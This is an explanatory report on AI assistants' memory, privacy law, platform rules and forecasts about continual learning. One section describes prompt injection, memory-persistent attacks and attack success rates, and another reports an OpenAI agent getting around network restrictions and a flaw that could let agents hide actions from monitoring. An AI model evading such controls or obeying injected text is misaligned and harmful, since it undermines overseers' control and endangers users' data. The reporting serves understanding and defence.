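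The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, largely over training. Dow Jones and the New York Post sued Perplexity in October 2024 over answers that draw on their articles, which bears more directly on current knowledge. Copyright protects an article's wording but not the facts it reports, such as a union suspending a strike. An assistant that reports such a fact in one sentence is therefore on firmer legal ground than one whose summary replaces the article, though how it got the article may still be disputed.

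If some news sites block an assistant, it can usually still read about a national rail strike in the union's notice and dozens of other reports. Blocking does more harm when only one local paper has the story, or when the answer depends on investigative reporting that nobody else has done.

### Whose permission covers a friend's allergy?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates or predicts things about a person, such as their interests, health or movements. A background profile that an assistant writes from someone's chats fits this definition. Profiling is lawful if the company has a legal basis for it, such as the user's consent, the need to provide a service the user has signed up for, or a legitimate interest that the user's rights do not outweigh.

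EU law gives stronger protection to data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A company generally needs explicit consent to process such data, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the stronger protection also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. A calendar with an appointment at a cancer clinic every three weeks would presumably count, even if no entry mentions an illness.

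The user can consent for themselves, but the shellfish allergy is health information about a guest, who may never have used the assistant. The user can write the allergy in a notebook because the GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities. That exemption doesn't cover a company that provides the means for storing the information. The company can't easily ask the guest for explicit consent, the user can't give it for them, and the GDPR has no exception written for this case.

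Email providers have always stored messages about third parties, so the law can hardly forbid an assistant to find one when the user asks. The harder case is a background process that reads the message unasked, infers that a guest has an allergy and stores this as a separate fact. Searching the mailbox only on request creates fewer new records about other people and leaves the original message where the user can delete it, but the assistant may fail to search when a message is relevant.

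Google's precautions illustrate the same conflict. Venkatachary says Gemini tries not to make unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, but will discuss them if the user asks. "Find a restaurant for Thursday" doesn't mention health, so unless Google treats allergies as a special case, a rule that protects the guest's privacy could also contribute to their being served prawns despite their allergy.

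An assistant's provider may also use personal data to train its models. Google doesn't train Gemini directly on a user's inbox or photo library, but it does train on prompts and answers, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that helped produce those answers. So a sentence from a friend's email could become training material if Gemini used it in an answer. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user has turned off "Improve the model for everyone". By default, it doesn't train on content from business accounts.

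American law is stricter for some organisations than for ordinary consumers. OpenAI turns its improved memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare. Administrators can turn it on, but the contract that lets OpenAI handle patient records under US health privacy law doesn't cover it, and OpenAI tells customers not to enter patient information when using it. A clinic therefore can't buy an assistant that remembers patient records across chats.

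### Deleting a chat and deleting a memory

Under the GDPR, people can ask a company to erase their data, and the company normally has a month to respond. With an assistant, the user first has to find every copy. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting the chat that mentioned the guest's allergy doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory of it.

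Connected apps add more copies. If ChatGPT found the allergy in Gmail, disconnecting Gmail stops it from reading more mail but does not delete past conversations that used the message. After a user deletes a saved memory, OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Changes can also take time to reach the rest of the system.

Users have no practical way to check whether their data has been deleted. In Kumari's *AI memory explained*, the software executive Sriram Subramanya points out that they usually can't see the vectors used for retrieval, the signals passed on to training or the data kept in logs. A company could delete all of these properly and still be unable to show the user that it had.

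A court can also override a deletion. In May 2025, in the New York Times case about the newspaper's articles, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. The order affected users who had no connection to the dispute. OpenAI's obligation to keep new conversations ended that September.

### Why features reach Europe late

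OpenAI held back the first version of dreaming in much of Europe, saying that local rules required further outside reviews. Paying users there got the feature in May 2025, only a month after the launch elsewhere, and it was switched off by default. Users outside those countries had to find the setting if they wanted to opt out.

Google's reasons are less clear. One may be the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest platforms. It requires Google to get consent before combining personal data from certain services, and Personal Intelligence is designed to combine data. But the Android Auto version also left out the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria, where the DMA doesn't apply. Differences in privacy law are a likelier reason there, or Google may have wanted a smaller launch.

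Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, is absent from the EU launch of iOS 27. MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) attributes this to the DMA's interoperability rules, which require Apple to give rivals' products access to its platform comparable to what its own products get. The rules don't ban Siri AI, but Apple decided not to launch it in the EU before reaching an agreement with regulators. Google launched Gemini's Android features first and dealt with the regulators afterwards.

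### Reading data on another company's phone

A rival assistant on an Android phone can't yet do everything Gemini can, because Google controls the operating system. About 60% of European mobile users have Android phones. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to change this for 11 features. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists what rivals will get free of charge. With the user's consent, their assistants will be able to respond to a spoken wake word, search the data that apps keep on the phone, make suggestions without being asked and operate apps in the background.

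In the dinner example, this could let ChatGPT or Claude read the calendar entry, find the guests in the phone's messages and tell them the new time. Google must provide these connections for Gmail, Calendar, Messages and several of its other apps. But other developers can choose whether to take part, and the measure on stored data covers only what their apps keep on the phone. If the restaurant booking is in an app whose developer refuses, the assistant can't search that app's data this way, even with the user's consent.

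Most of the changes are due with Android 18, and no later than 1 August 2027. Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words. It may restrict five of the features to companies that meet privacy and security standards. These five, which include much of what separates an assistant from a chatbot, are screen automation, actions inside apps, control of system settings, access to stored app data, and suggestions based on what the user is doing.

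Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this arrangement because Google helps run the certification and so regains some discretion over its competitors. The Commission has limited that discretion. The criteria must be objective, independent bodies take part in certification, and each decision must come within four weeks. Some vetting also seems justified, since a malicious app that can read the screen and operate other apps could do great harm. It won't be clear whether Google uses its role fairly until after May 2027, when companies can first apply.

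A second order, on public information, requires Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines from January 2027, including chatbots that offer search, at a price set by a formula. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) presents this as a way to help rivals improve their search. The data could narrow Google's lead in finding current pages, but the order doesn't give rivals the right to read a page whose publisher has refused them.

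A user may allow an assistant to do something that a platform forbids. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon's site for users. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the customer's rights. Amazon argued that outside agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision to refuse them. If Amazon's view prevails, an assistant that can book a table in any app would need thousands of agreements with platforms.

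Moving memories between assistants is easier, because the user can copy text. The GDPR gives people a right to take their data elsewhere, but EU regulators' guidance limits this right to data the person provided, including through their use of a service. Chats should qualify, but the conclusions a company has drawn from them probably don't, so the right may not cover an assistant's profile of the user. Google's import tool avoids this problem by having the user ask the old assistant to write a profile.

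Gaertner (2026) notes in *A Durable Synthesis of You* that such a profile consists of what a system inferred its user meant from passing remarks over months. Google's demonstration shows the finished text with a button to add it to Gemini. Anyone who accepts it unread may carry over an old address, a joke the first assistant recorded as fact, or a friend's medical details.

### Private data, outside text and the power to act

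An assistant becomes dangerous when it combines private data, text from outsiders, and the ability to send messages or change things. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. An assistant that only reads private mail can't do much harm, and neither can one that reads strangers' web pages but has no private data and no way to act. The dinner needs all three parts of the trifecta, since the assistant has to read the guest list, check the strike on the web and write to the restaurant.

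Prompt injection is text in a web page, message or file that an assistant wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its user's request and a stranger's web page as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark which part is which and train the model to follow only the user, but the model still has to distinguish them correctly each time. Unlike the misleading articles discussed earlier, prompt injection can change an assistant's actions as well as its answers. Anirban Mukherji, the head of an identity-security company, told Kumari that attackers no longer need to break into individual accounts if they can manipulate an assistant connected to all of them.

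Memory can make such an attack last. The harmful text normally leaves the context window when the conversation ends, but if the assistant has saved a false fact or instruction from it, that entry can influence later chats about other subjects. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this with ChatGPT in 2024. Deleting the conversation might not remove the entry, because ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, according to OpenAI's help page. An assistant can reduce the risk by recording where each memory came from and by asking the user before it saves anything it learned from an outside page.

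Developers have published some figures on how often attacks get past their defences. In August 2025 Anthropic tested an early version of Claude's browser extension against attacks, which succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. That November it reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards, and still considered this a meaningful risk. Google says it has made Personal Intelligence more resistant to prompt injection, but Venkatachary gives no figures.

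A low attack success rate in a developer's own test may not hold against a more patient attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attackers who could adapt to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. These were research defences, not complete products with several layers of protection, and all these figures predate the current models.

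Even a 1% success rate would matter at the scale of a popular assistant. If one user in a thousand encountered an attack each month, 1.2 billion users would face 1.2 million attacks a month, and 12,000 would succeed. Most might do little damage. But an attack that works on one copy of a model will probably work on others, whereas a human assistant who falls for a fraudulent email harms one employer.

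Another approach limits what a deceived model can do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system in which one model makes a plan from the user's request alone. A second model reads outside text but can't use any tools, and ordinary software checks where each piece of data came from before allowing an action. The system completed 77% of a standard set of tasks with firm security guarantees, compared with 84% for an unprotected one. It suits "move my dinner if the strike goes ahead", because the assistant can plan before it reads the news, but is much less suited to "do whatever the restaurant's email asks", because the plan has to come from the email.

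Products also ask users to confirm important actions. This works for a payment or a message to a stranger. But an assistant that asks about every calendar change needs more supervision than a human one, and people tend to approve frequent requests without reading them. A sensible compromise is to let the assistant make changes that are easy to undo, but require it to ask before sending private data to anyone new.

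An assistant that can act can also cause trouble when nobody is attacking it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during a training exercise and contacted an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause appears to have applied only inside the company. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training and "internal inference" on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting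 its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

### How many people switch these features on?

Google and OpenAI don't seem to have published the share of users who connect a mailbox, and there is little independent survey evidence on it. Surveys of attitudes are a poor substitute. Kumari cites a 2026 study by the technology company Cisco in which trust in AI was rising but consumers were still concerned about how organisations use their data. Someone with that concern can still connect their mailbox because they're tired of looking up booking numbers.

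People's behaviour suggests some willingness to share personal information. In the four-country study of ChatGPT use described earlier, people included something personal in a concrete request in a fifth or more of conversations. But typing in one fact for one question reveals much less than giving an assistant access to ten years of mail. Gaertner describes a newsletter that encourages busy women to tell ChatGPT about their work and children once, so they don't have to keep explaining. Its author also shows them how to review and delete what ChatGPT remembers.

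Default settings make uptake figures hard to interpret. Google leaves connected apps off until the user turns them on, so a count of connections would reflect users' deliberate choices. Where memory is on by default, many accounts will have it only because their owners never opened the settings. A more useful figure would be the share of people who connect their mail and calendar and still have them connected three months later, after seeing the assistant make some mistakes.

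## What was predicted, and how have the predictions fared?

For at least ten years, people in the industry have predicted an AI assistant that knows its user. Since 2025, the debate has mostly been about learning on the job. The table below assigns each of twelve forecasts to one or more of the four levels of "solved": looking up current facts (1), recalling facts about a user (2), applying them with judgement (3) and learning on the job (4). None of the twelve is mainly about level 1, perhaps because chatbots could already search the web when most of the forecasts were made.

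The oldest forecast is in Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Your robot personal assistant will know when you're stressed, tired or hungry*, which the World Economic Forum published in a series on the top emerging technologies of 2016. Tech Newsday's *DeepMind's co-founder predicts AI assistants for everyone within 5 years* (2023) reports a forecast by Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI. Taylor (2023), in *Bill Gates predicts everyone will have an AI-powered personal assistant*, quotes the Microsoft co-founder's blog. The other forecasts come from Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken.

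| Forecaster and date | Claim | Deadline | Level | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 2016 | Most people can afford a personal assistant "soon—maybe even this year" | 2016, or the "next few years" | 2, 3 | Missed |
| Suleyman, September 2023 | Everyone has an assistant that will "know you" and your personal history | September 2028 | 2, 3 | Open |
| Gates, November 2023 | Anyone online can have an assistant "far beyond today's technology" | November 2028 | 2, 3 | Open, partly met |
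| Douglas and Bricken, by June 2025 | Agents reliably do a person's taxes on a computer | End of 2026 | 3 | Not shown |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds that AI does a small business's taxes "end-to-end" | 2028 | 3 | Open |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds that AI learns any white-collar job as a human does | 2032 | 4 | Open |
| Amodei, July 2025 | Continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems" | None | 4 | Impossible to grade |
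| Douglas, late 2025 | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" | End of 2026 | 4 | Missed on a strict reading |
| Patel, December 2025 | AI companies probably release something "which they call continual learning" | End of 2026 | 4 | Partly met |
| Patel, December 2025 | Human-level continual learning may take 5 to 10 more years | About 2031 to 2036 | 4 | Open |
| Amodei, February 2026 | "Good chance" of solving continual learning | February 2028 | 4 | Open |
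| Amodei, February 2026 | Even odds of an AI video editor as good as a human with six months' experience | Between 2027 and early 2029 | 4 | Open |

A single forecast at even odds can't turn out right or wrong. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. With p = 0.5 the score is 0.25 either way, so Patel's dates are best read as when he thinks the event becomes more likely than not. Amodei took a bigger risk by putting the chance of an AI editor within ten years at 95% or more. At 95%, he would score 0.0025 if it arrives by then and 0.9025 if it doesn't.

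### An assistant for everyone

Russell expected an assistant to cost as much as a few lattes a month, which was roughly right, since a $20 subscription now buys one with memory. He also recognized that the assistants of 2016 lacked what he called context. A human assistant knows who matters to their employer and when the employer is too busy or tired to be interrupted. But he seems to have expected software to gain this knowledge once it could connect to people's messages, calendars and household devices. Assistants can now read many of these records, and they still overlook or misread facts.

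Suleyman's forecast has 21 months left. Taken literally, it will almost certainly fail, since ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are only about one person in seven. If "everyone" means everyone who has a phone and wants an assistant, the forecast is close to coming true for basic memory, which free users already have.

Newspapers reported a firmer deadline for assistants than Gates had given. In Taylor's quotations, the five years apply to his claim that software would "change completely", while he predicts assistants "in the near future". His examples set a high standard. If a friend has just had surgery, the assistant offers to send flowers and can order them. If the user wants to see an old roommate, it arranges a time with the roommate's assistant and mentions beforehand that the roommate's oldest child has started college. Some products now make suggestions unprompted, as Gates predicted.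 But most of those that can also carry out errands require an expensive plan, so they aren't yet available to everyone online.

### Learning on the job

Amodei's best-known remark on continual learning was more cautious than later reports suggest. *Transformer* dates it to August 2025 and quotes him as having "some evidence" that the problem is easier than it looks. According to Singju Post's transcript (2025), the interview came out on 30 July and he said "maybe some evidence". He didn't say what the evidence was. He expected larger models "plus a slightly different way of thinking about things" to solve the problem, but gave no date.

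Douglas did give a date, but whether his forecast comes true depends on what he meant by "satisfying". On a strict reading, an assistant would have to change its weights for an individual user, and none of those described above does. On a looser reading, an assistant with good notes might satisfy a user, but showing this would require comparing it with a fresh copy, and no developer seems to have published such a test. Unless one does so in the last days of December, the forecast will have failed.

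Douglas and Bricken's forecast about computer use has the same deadline. As Patel describes it, a user would say "Go do my taxes", and the agent would search the user's email and shopping orders, write to people for missing invoices, and ask about doubtful expenses before submitting the form. Companies now sell agents that can do parts of this. Reliability is the hard part, because one wrong deduction can cost the user more than the agent saves.

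Patel's December 2025 forecast has fared better. He expected continual learning to arrive gradually, with no single moment when a company would announce that it had solved the problem. He compared it to in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from examples in its context window, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers have been improving ever since. He expected an imperfect first version of continual learning in 2026 that competitors would soon copy. OpenAI's new memory system from June fits the gradual part of this forecast, but OpenAI presents it as memory, not continual learning, so Patel was only partly right about the label.

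In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei when Patel would have no preference between a human video editor and an AI after working with each for six months. Amodei's 50/50 guess was one to two years, or perhaps one to three. The latest date in that range is early 2029, only three years before the date to which Patel gives even odds, but Patel's date is for a stricter standard, an AI that could learn any white-collar job this way. Patel's rating of language models for work such as choosing clips had meanwhile risen from five out of ten to perhaps seven, but he still hired people to do it.

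### Siri, from demonstration to product

In June 2024 Apple demonstrated a version of Siri that could use a person's emails, messages, notes and photos, and promised it for iOS 18. It then postponed the feature repeatedly. SlashGear's *We Tried The New Siri Beta* (2026) reports that Apple paid $250 million to people who had bought iPhones for the new Siri.

Developers could start testing the replacement, Siri AI, on 8 June 2026 (MacRumors, *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released*, 2026). The public version followed on 14 September, 27 months after the original demonstration. Apple had trained its models with the help of Google's Gemini (Engadget, *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14*, 2026).

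The test version largely did what Apple had shown in 2024. SlashGear's reviewer asked deliberately vague questions, and Siri identified the reviewer's Japanese homework from a conversation with a tutor. It also named the next book in a series based on those the reviewer had read. Siri had "plenty of misfires" but succeeded more often than it failed.

For the dinner, Siri could probably manage the calendar but perhaps not the restaurant booking. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* lists moving a meeting to another day among the things it can do. Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* describes trying requests from an old Siri demonstration on the June test version. It found a romantic Italian restaurant "near my office", although the old Siri had always had trouble with the office. When asked to book a table, it sometimes replied that it couldn't and suggested calling the restaurant.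 According to *The New Siri AI*, Siri can look at the screen, but it can't tap through an app as a person would. In any app, it can only use the actions that the developer has made available to it.

A company can demonstrate an assistant on one phone whose data is already indexed, but Apple had to make Siri AI work on millions of phones, which accounts for much of the delay between its announcement and everyday use. SlashGear's reviewer waited a couple of days for an iPhone to finish indexing and more than a week for an iPad. Users also had to join a waiting list. In early November, AppleInsider's *Siri AI waitlist is (mostly) a thing of the past* (2026) reported that Apple now needed the list only at busy times. Siri AI supported only English at launch, as Gizmodo's *Here’s When You Can Finally Download iOS 27 and Siri AI* explains, and Apple announced more languages on 26 October. On iPhones,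 it requires a 15 Pro or newer, and at first people in the EU could use it only on a Mac.

Reviewers disagreed about Siri AI. Tsai (2026) collects several of their verdicts in *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)*. David Pogue, who ran 125 tests on it, calls it "a life changer". Federico Viticci finds its models weaker than the competition and would still use ChatGPT for anything beyond simple questions. But he values Siri because it can do things inside Apple's apps that no outside agent can, an advantage that comes from Apple's control of the phone.

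By November SlashGear was less enthusiastic. *4 Disadvantages Of Using The New Siri (And How To Switch Back)* recommends that many people switch Siri AI off until Apple has fixed it. Its main complaint is that simple commands have become slower. The old Siri turned on the lights almost instantly, while the new one can take 20 seconds to turn them off from an Apple Watch. The reviewer also tried dozens of commands with the phone in airplane mode, and none worked. The new Siri is better at hard requests, but this reviewer mostly uses it for easy ones, which it handles less dependably than before.

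It also gets current facts wrong. BGR's *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* reports that Siri found holiday dates in the reviewer's email, then found a friend's message confirming a free transfer from the airport. But when the reviewer asked about a film, Siri said it wasn't playing at all. Gemini found it playing in a neighbouring city, ten minutes away by car.

Siri AI searches existing records and apparently doesn't build a profile of its user. RBC-Ukraine's *Масштабний збій Siri в iOS 27*, citing Macworld, reports that Siri AI has no long-term memory of earlier interactions. So it may find a mention of a shellfish allergy in a friend's old text message, but probably not one the user made only to Siri. Apple has delivered roughly what it demonstrated, two years late and still labeled beta, but this covers only part of level 2 and little of level 3.

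### How reliable is reliable enough?

If an assistant handles 80% of requests correctly and its errors are independent, it will get five in a row right about one time in three. A presenter who rehearses can therefore easily show a perfect run, while a customer who makes ten requests a day will see two failures on average. Both can describe the assistant accurately and still disagree about whether it works.

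The same data can also support very different dates. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that scores on OSWorld, a test in which models operate a computer, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months. The error rate therefore fell from 85% to about 33%, halving roughly every 11 months. If that continued, it would reach 5% in mid-2028 and 1% in the second half of 2030. Two people who agreed on the trend would therefore give dates two years apart if one accepted a 5% error rate and the other only 1%. Amodei gave the early score from memory and newer models may have improved faster, so these dates are only an illustration. But mid-2028 is close to Patel's date for small-business taxes, which he reached in a different way.

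### Different tests for the same word

In 2023, Patel asked Amodei for a forecast, and Amodei predicted that in three years, people who talked to an AI system for an hour would find it hard to tell from a well-educated human. Patel accepts that this came true, as it did, but he was disappointed because he had assumed that such a system would also be able to do much of an office employee's work.

Patel and Amodei may end up with the same kind of misunderstanding about the video editor. Patel describes an AI that improves over months of practice, while Amodei describes one that prepares by looking through all the earlier interviews and the history of edits, checking how viewers responded online, and asking Patel and his staff questions. If its results were as good as a human editor's, Patel would have no reason to prefer the human, and the forecast would have come true by Amodei's standard.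 But the AI might have learned nothing from doing the job, so it could still fail a test of level 4.

People use "continual learning" to mean different things. In February 2026 Baseten (2026), a company that sells software and computing for running AI models, called it "essentially solved" for narrow tasks such as extracting data from documents, referring to repeatedly retraining a specialised model. Bing Liu, the textbook author, told Transformer that human-level learning would require much more. The system would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and add what it learned without losing what it knew. Shibhansh Dohare, another researcher in the field, points out that people who discuss the subject online usually mean language models, while many academics also mean robots, which encounter far more unfamiliar situations.

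The forecasting site Manifold, where people bet play money, uses yet another definition in its market *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, which stood at 40% in September 2025. To count, a breakthrough has to come from a new idea, work for general language models and amount to more than an impressive paper. But a model that handles very long contexts better could qualify, even if its weights never change. The market apparently had only twelve traders, so the 40% figure is little better than a small group's opinion.

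Forecasts of artificial general intelligence may come true even if AI assistants gain neither current nor personal knowledge. On the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use, scores could reach 90 out of 100 without any progress on memory. Anthropic's forecast, which Patel read out to Amodei, is that in late 2026 or early 2027 AI systems will have the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners and be able to use the same computer interfaces as office workers and work with the physical world. A system could do all of that without knowing anything about its user or the past year's events.

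### What the forecasters have to sell

Many of the most optimistic forecasts come from people who would profit if customers and investors believed them. When Suleyman predicted an assistant for everyone, his company offered one called Pi. Amodei and Douglas work for a company that sells models. Sceptics can also have a financial interest. Engram and Gwern's start-up both need customers who think that notes aren't enough.

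Not all the incentives favour predicting early dates for continual learning. Amodei argued in both interviews that AI could transform the economy without it, and in February he put the possible market at trillions of dollars a year. That position is convenient for Anthropic, whose current products can't learn this way. But it also gives a small reason to take the forecast more seriously, because the company doesn't need it to be true.

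Company insiders may also know about unpublished results. Outsiders can't check "maybe some evidence", but it isn't worthless. A company's spending is probably a better guide than its head's statements in an interview, because spending mistakes are expensive. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying more computing power if such capable systems were so close. Amodei replied that he was less sure how soon the revenue would follow, and that being wrong by a couple of years could be ruinous. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, finds that Anthropic's actions don't fully reflect its optimism, but considers some caution reasonable for a company growing so fast. Anthropic is evidently preparing in case its forecasts are several years too early.

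### Following the trend or waiting for a new method

Amodei's main argument is that reasoning also looked like a fundamental obstacle for language models around 2023, until it turned out that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, was enough to overcome it. He expects continual learning to prove solvable too. One approach he suggests is a much longer context window. In July 2025 he told the interviewer Kantrowitz that nothing in principle prevents a window of 100 million words, about as many as a person hears in a lifetime.

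That would be about 133 million tokens, well over a hundred times the window of Gemini 3. Patel points out that windows grew about fourfold a year between 2020 and 2023, from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000, and that progress then slowed. At the earlier rate, Amodei's window would be three and a half years away. But the largest windows have stopped growing. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, could already hold about two million tokens according to Transformer, twice as many as Gemini 3. One likely reason is cost, since reading 133 million tokens at Opus 5.5's price would cost about $530 per question. Amodei considers this an engineering problem, and cheaper caches may help, but windows need to start growing again before anyone can extrapolate the trend.

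The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning: When Memories Get Good* makes a more modest forecast from similar premises. It predicts that notes and better use of long contexts will become "quite useful" over 2026 and 2027, without any new theory. The forecast has held up well so far. OpenAI's scores for recalling facts about a user rose by 15 points between its 2025 and 2026 systems.

Patel also relies on past progress, but he focuses on how long it took. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took four years, and in 2025 he thought that computer use was still at the GPT-2 stage. He expected it to be harder than text because developers have no huge archive of recorded computer work to train on, and because an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the task correctly, which slows training. Patel adds that even ideas that seem obvious afterwards, such as training on problems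 with checkable answers, can take years to work out. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which used that idea, came two years after GPT-4.

Patel and Bricken disagree about how much office work AI could automate without a new method. Bricken argued that even if AI progress stopped, companies could collect enough data on office tasks to automate them within five years. Patel thinks that if progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because the systems still couldn't build up knowledge of a particular workplace.

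Several researchers agree that something is missing. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shares Patel's view of the problem. Andrej Karpathy, another founding member, expects a major change in the algorithms and thinks the solution is "three or four or five" important papers away. Ali Behrouz, lead author of Google's Nested Learning, doubts that his own method is enough. But a new method may not take long. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas he has already developed. When Kantrowitz asked whether AI might need new techniques, Amodei answered that Anthropic develops them every day.

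Reaching the end of 2026 without an AI editor that matches an experienced human won't settle the argument. Suppose the chance of one arriving is the same every month. If Amodei is right that the odds are even within two years, there was a 75% chance that none would arrive in the ten months after his February interview. If Patel is right about 2032, that chance was about 91%. Someone who gave the two views equal weight in February should now give Amodei's about 45%. By the same calculation, if there is still no such editor in early 2029, that weight should fall to about a third.
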